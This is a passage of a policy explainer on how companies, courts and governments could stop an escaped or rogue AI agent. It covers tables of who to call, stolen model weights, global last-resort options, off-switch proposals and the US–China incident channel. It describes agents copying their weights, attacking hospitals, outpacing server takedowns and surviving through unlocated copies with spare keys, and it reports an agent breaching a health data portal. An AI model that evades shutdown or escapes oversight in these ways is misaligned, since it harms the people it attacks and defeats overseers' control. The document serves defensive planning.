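| The two developers | Cancel the stolen keys and watch for new ones | Their terms of service | Minutes, once they know which keys |
| The three hosting companies | Isolate the servers and preserve their contents | Their terms of service, or a court order if they refuse | Hours at home, perhaps days abroad |
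| The file-sharing service | Freeze the account and keep the messages | Its terms of service | Hours |
| Owners of the systems under attack | Block the agent's addresses and replace passwords | Control of their own systems | Minutes to hours |
| Federal investigators and a judge | Compel a company that refuses | Computer-crime law and emergency court orders | A day or more |

No one in the table can give orders to all the others. The two developers, three hosts and file-sharing service all have to act for the stop to be complete. If each has a 90% chance of getting the right person to act within an hour, and these chances are independent, the chance that all six do so is only 53%. If each company's chance were 98%, the combined chance would be 89%. A tested list of emergency contacts could make a large difference without any new technology.

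The companies should also act at the same time if they can. An agent that needs ten minutes to rent a new server will add servers faster than people can close them if each closure takes an hour, and the first closure may warn it. But waiting until everyone is ready gives the agent more time to do harm. If it is already damaging something important, whoever can cut it off should do so immediately.

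Investigators have some experience of this from botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Perez cites two emergency court orders against them, from 2010 and 2011. In the 2011 case, against the Coreflood botnet, the US government replaced the criminals' control servers with its own and used them to send infected machines a command to stop running the malware. An agent whose copies can each decide what to do might have no central server to replace. Perez also points out that even if a judge acts quickly, investigators still need time to notice a threat and find the machines behind it.

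An American judge's order might also have no force against a host in another country, and investigators would then need help from that country's government. Courts have differed on orders with worldwide reach. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that made Google remove search results worldwide, but in 2019 the European Union's highest court declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case. Agents have already acted across borders. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

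Any copy at a fourth host that nobody has identified would keep running. If it held the right files and some unused keys, it could restart the others.

### Copied weights on computers nobody has located

In the hardest case, someone has stolen a frontier model's weights, or an AI agent has copied them out, and the model is attacking hospitals from unknown machines. Cancelling access keys does nothing because the model can run without its developer.

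| Whom to call | What they could do | Under what authority | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Describe how the model behaves and what weaknesses it has | None over the copies | Hours to days |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Look for customers whose use fits, and shut down any they find | Their terms of service | Days, and only on their own machines |
| Police and intelligence agencies | Trace payments and network traffic, then seize the machines | Warrants, and foreign governments' consent | Days to months |
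| Websites that distribute models | Take down the file | Their terms of service or a court order | Hours, with no effect on existing copies |
| Hospitals and other targets | Disconnect exposed systems and work without them | Control of their own systems | Minutes to hours, if they have practised |

A large model would be easier to find because it needs several AI chips, which narrows the search to data centres and a limited number of private owners. But the thieves could use hijacked accounts to hide among thousands of legitimate customers, and a smaller model would need less equipment.

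Nobody could be sure that the search had found every copy. Perez describes a 2021 case in which an American regulator ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the models it had built from customers' pictures. The regulator relied on the company's sworn statement that it had done so, because outsiders can't readily confirm that weights are gone. A statement from someone who had stolen weights would be even less reliable.

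All the copies might therefore keep running for some time. The most useful early work would be to protect the targets by fixing the flaws the model is exploiting and switching essential services to their fallbacks.

Governments would also have to work out who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players acted as National Security Council members advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The fictional agents had taken control of robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. One of the players' main needs was to find out who was behind the attack, since an escaped agent calls for a different response from an attack by a foreign government.

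Preventing the theft of model weights would be much easier than undoing it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends, among other measures, that governments strengthen the security of model weights.

### Global measures of last resort

If a rogue AI spread worldwide and threatened huge numbers of people, a government might consider measures that would otherwise be unthinkable. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses options that could have global reach and that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice.

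| Option | Expected effect on the AI | Damage to everyone else | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, which send out a pulse that damages electronics | Highly uncertain, because buildings shield much of the equipment inside them | Massive damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war | About 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land |
| Shutting down the routing of internet traffic | Slows its spread and coordination, unless it finds other routes | Severe harm to the economy and essential services | Needs control of the largest network companies, most of them probably outside the US |
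| Shutting down the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses | Possibly little, since an AI could use the numerical addresses | Most name lookups fail after about a day | Nine of the 12 organisations that run its core have US headquarters |
| Physically disconnecting internet exchanges and undersea cables | Slows traffic but probably doesn't halt it | Severe disruption, perhaps cutting off whole regions | A complete disconnection is impossible in any useful time |
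| "Digital vermin", programs that spread and use up computing power | Might deny the AI the computers it needs | Could spread out of control | Speculative |
| A "hunter/killer" AI that finds and deletes the rogue one | Might remove it | Could become a second rogue AI | Speculative, and the limits that keep it safe might make it too weak |

Vermeer expects none of these to work reliably. The nuclear option looks worst, even apart from the danger that other nuclear powers would mistake it for an attack and respond. Large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings, while power lines are exposed, so the pulse could harm the people fighting the AI more than the AI itself. The internet measures would contain the system without removing it, and people would then have to hunt down the copies without the internet.

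He considers the software tools more likely to work, but nobody has built them. The tools would also have to break into other people's computers on a large scale, and a government that released one might be unable to recall it.

These conclusions apply to an extreme case, in which Vermeer assumes the AI can survive without people to maintain its machines. He leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he would prefer wherever people can identify the target. He also thinks that planning with other countries before a crisis would make more options available than any country has alone.

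### Proposals to build an off-switch in advance

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants governments to do this planning now. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means of restricting dangerous AI development and use around the world. A "Halt" is a global moratorium on frontier AI that would last, possibly for decades, until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely. A government could support building the Off Switch without committing to a Halt.

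Barnett and Scher use their own judgement to rate their plan against three other futures. In one, the US government races to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide. In another, private companies continue with little regulation, much as now. In the third, countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other harmful lock-in |
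|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The last column bears on the most serious objection to an off-switch, that it concentrates power. Whoever monitored the world's AI chips and could order them to stop could also deny them to a political opponent or a commercial rival. Barnett and Scher rate this kind of danger no lower under their own plan than under light regulation. Spreading control among several countries would reduce the danger, but would also give each of them a chance to delay a stop.

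They also acknowledge that their plan would be hard to carry out and would delay AI's benefits. Their paper lists about 400 research questions, including how to win governments' support and how international a Halt would have to be, but does not offer a design. Their later paper with a third colleague, which rated the readiness of data-centre and chip controls, covers the technical side of a Halt.

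*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a simpler plan, with separate switches for companies, governments and the world as a whole. If a leader found that a system trained with a certain amount of computing power was catastrophically dangerous, they would alert other leaders, and every country would shut down systems trained with close to that amount.

Officials could apply this rule quickly because they wouldn't have to examine each model. But training compute is a poor guide to which models are faulty. If one model had a fault in its training, the rule would also stop sound models of a similar size and leave a smaller one with the same fault running. The other leaders would also have to trust the evidence, and a government that was behind in AI could gain by raising a false alarm.

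ControlAI proposes testing the arrangement by shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months and penalizing companies that don't take part. Customers already lose far more than ten minutes a year to ordinary outages. A drill would be more disruptive than an ordinary outage of the same length because customers couldn't switch to another supplier, but this would also show which hospitals and banks had a working fallback. It would reveal less about a real emergency, which would come without warning and in which the AI system might not cooperate.

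### What the US–China channel covers

The United States and China make the most powerful models, so an international off-switch would need both to agree. So far they have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. After a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for such incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

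The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He also says in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the two countries expect to exchange good practice on testing models before release. Neither government has announced a duty to stop anything. As of 17 November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

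Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That principle concerns who makes decisions and wouldn't help anyone stop an escaped agent.

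Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he thinks the channel is likely to be used if an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports.

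The July break-in shows why domestic reporting has to come first. If the agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Washington could not have warned Beijing, because OpenAI didn't yet know that the agents were its own. Chinese officials might have made better use of the channel by describing the attack and asking whether any American company recognised it, which might have spared both sides a week of suspecting that it was deliberate.

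The US and China seem far from agreeing on anything beyond warnings. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported that Beijing has objected to measures that could keep it from catching up in AI. A shared off-switch might well have that effect. Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

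### What could be ready in weeks, months and years

Some preparations need no treaty, and some need no new law.

| When | What | Who would have to act | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Emergency contacts at every large developer and hosting company, tested at night and at weekends | The companies | Guess |
| Weeks | Inventories of agents, with their models, credentials and suppliers | Every organisation that runs agents | Guess, and large firms may need longer |
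| Weeks | A first drill in which several companies stop one test agent together | Developers, hosts and a few customers | Guess |
| Months | A legal power to order a stop, with duties for hosts as well as developers | Congress and the Department of Homeland Security | Partly sourced: the AI Kill Switch Act would allow 90 days for the main rule, but nobody knows when Congress might pass it |
| Months | A staffed US–China channel with an agreed threshold | Both governments | Guess, from a precedent: the Moscow–Washington hotline opened ten months after the Cuban missile crisis |
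| Up to a year | Licences added to existing chips through a firmware update | Chip makers and a regulator | Sourced: Petrie's 2024 estimate |
| Five and a half to eight years | Secure chips with built-in licensing in widespread use | Chip makers and governments | Sourced: CNAS's estimate for development plus Ansari's for adoption |
| Years | International inspection of AI data centres | Rival governments | Guess |

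Perez's incidents give a rough idea of what each stage could achieve. Of the 972 systems that nobody stopped, 35% could have been stopped with existing means, so contacts and drills might have helped. The legal authority to stop them was missing for another 52%, and the technology for the remaining 13%. For agents alone, 57% could have been stopped with existing means, while legal authority was missing for 6% and technology for 37%.

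Legal authority's small share among the agents in the database probably understates how much it matters now. Many of those agents were machines with one operator, whereas an agent running across six companies can survive because one of them refuses to act. A joint drill would show which companies need a legal order before they will help, and legislators could then write laws to address those gaps.

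Governments and chip makers should start on slow measures, such as secure chips, without waiting for quick ones, such as a contact list. Starting the contact list a year late only delays it by a year, but if secure chips arrive a year late, another year's production of ordinary chips will already be in data centres.
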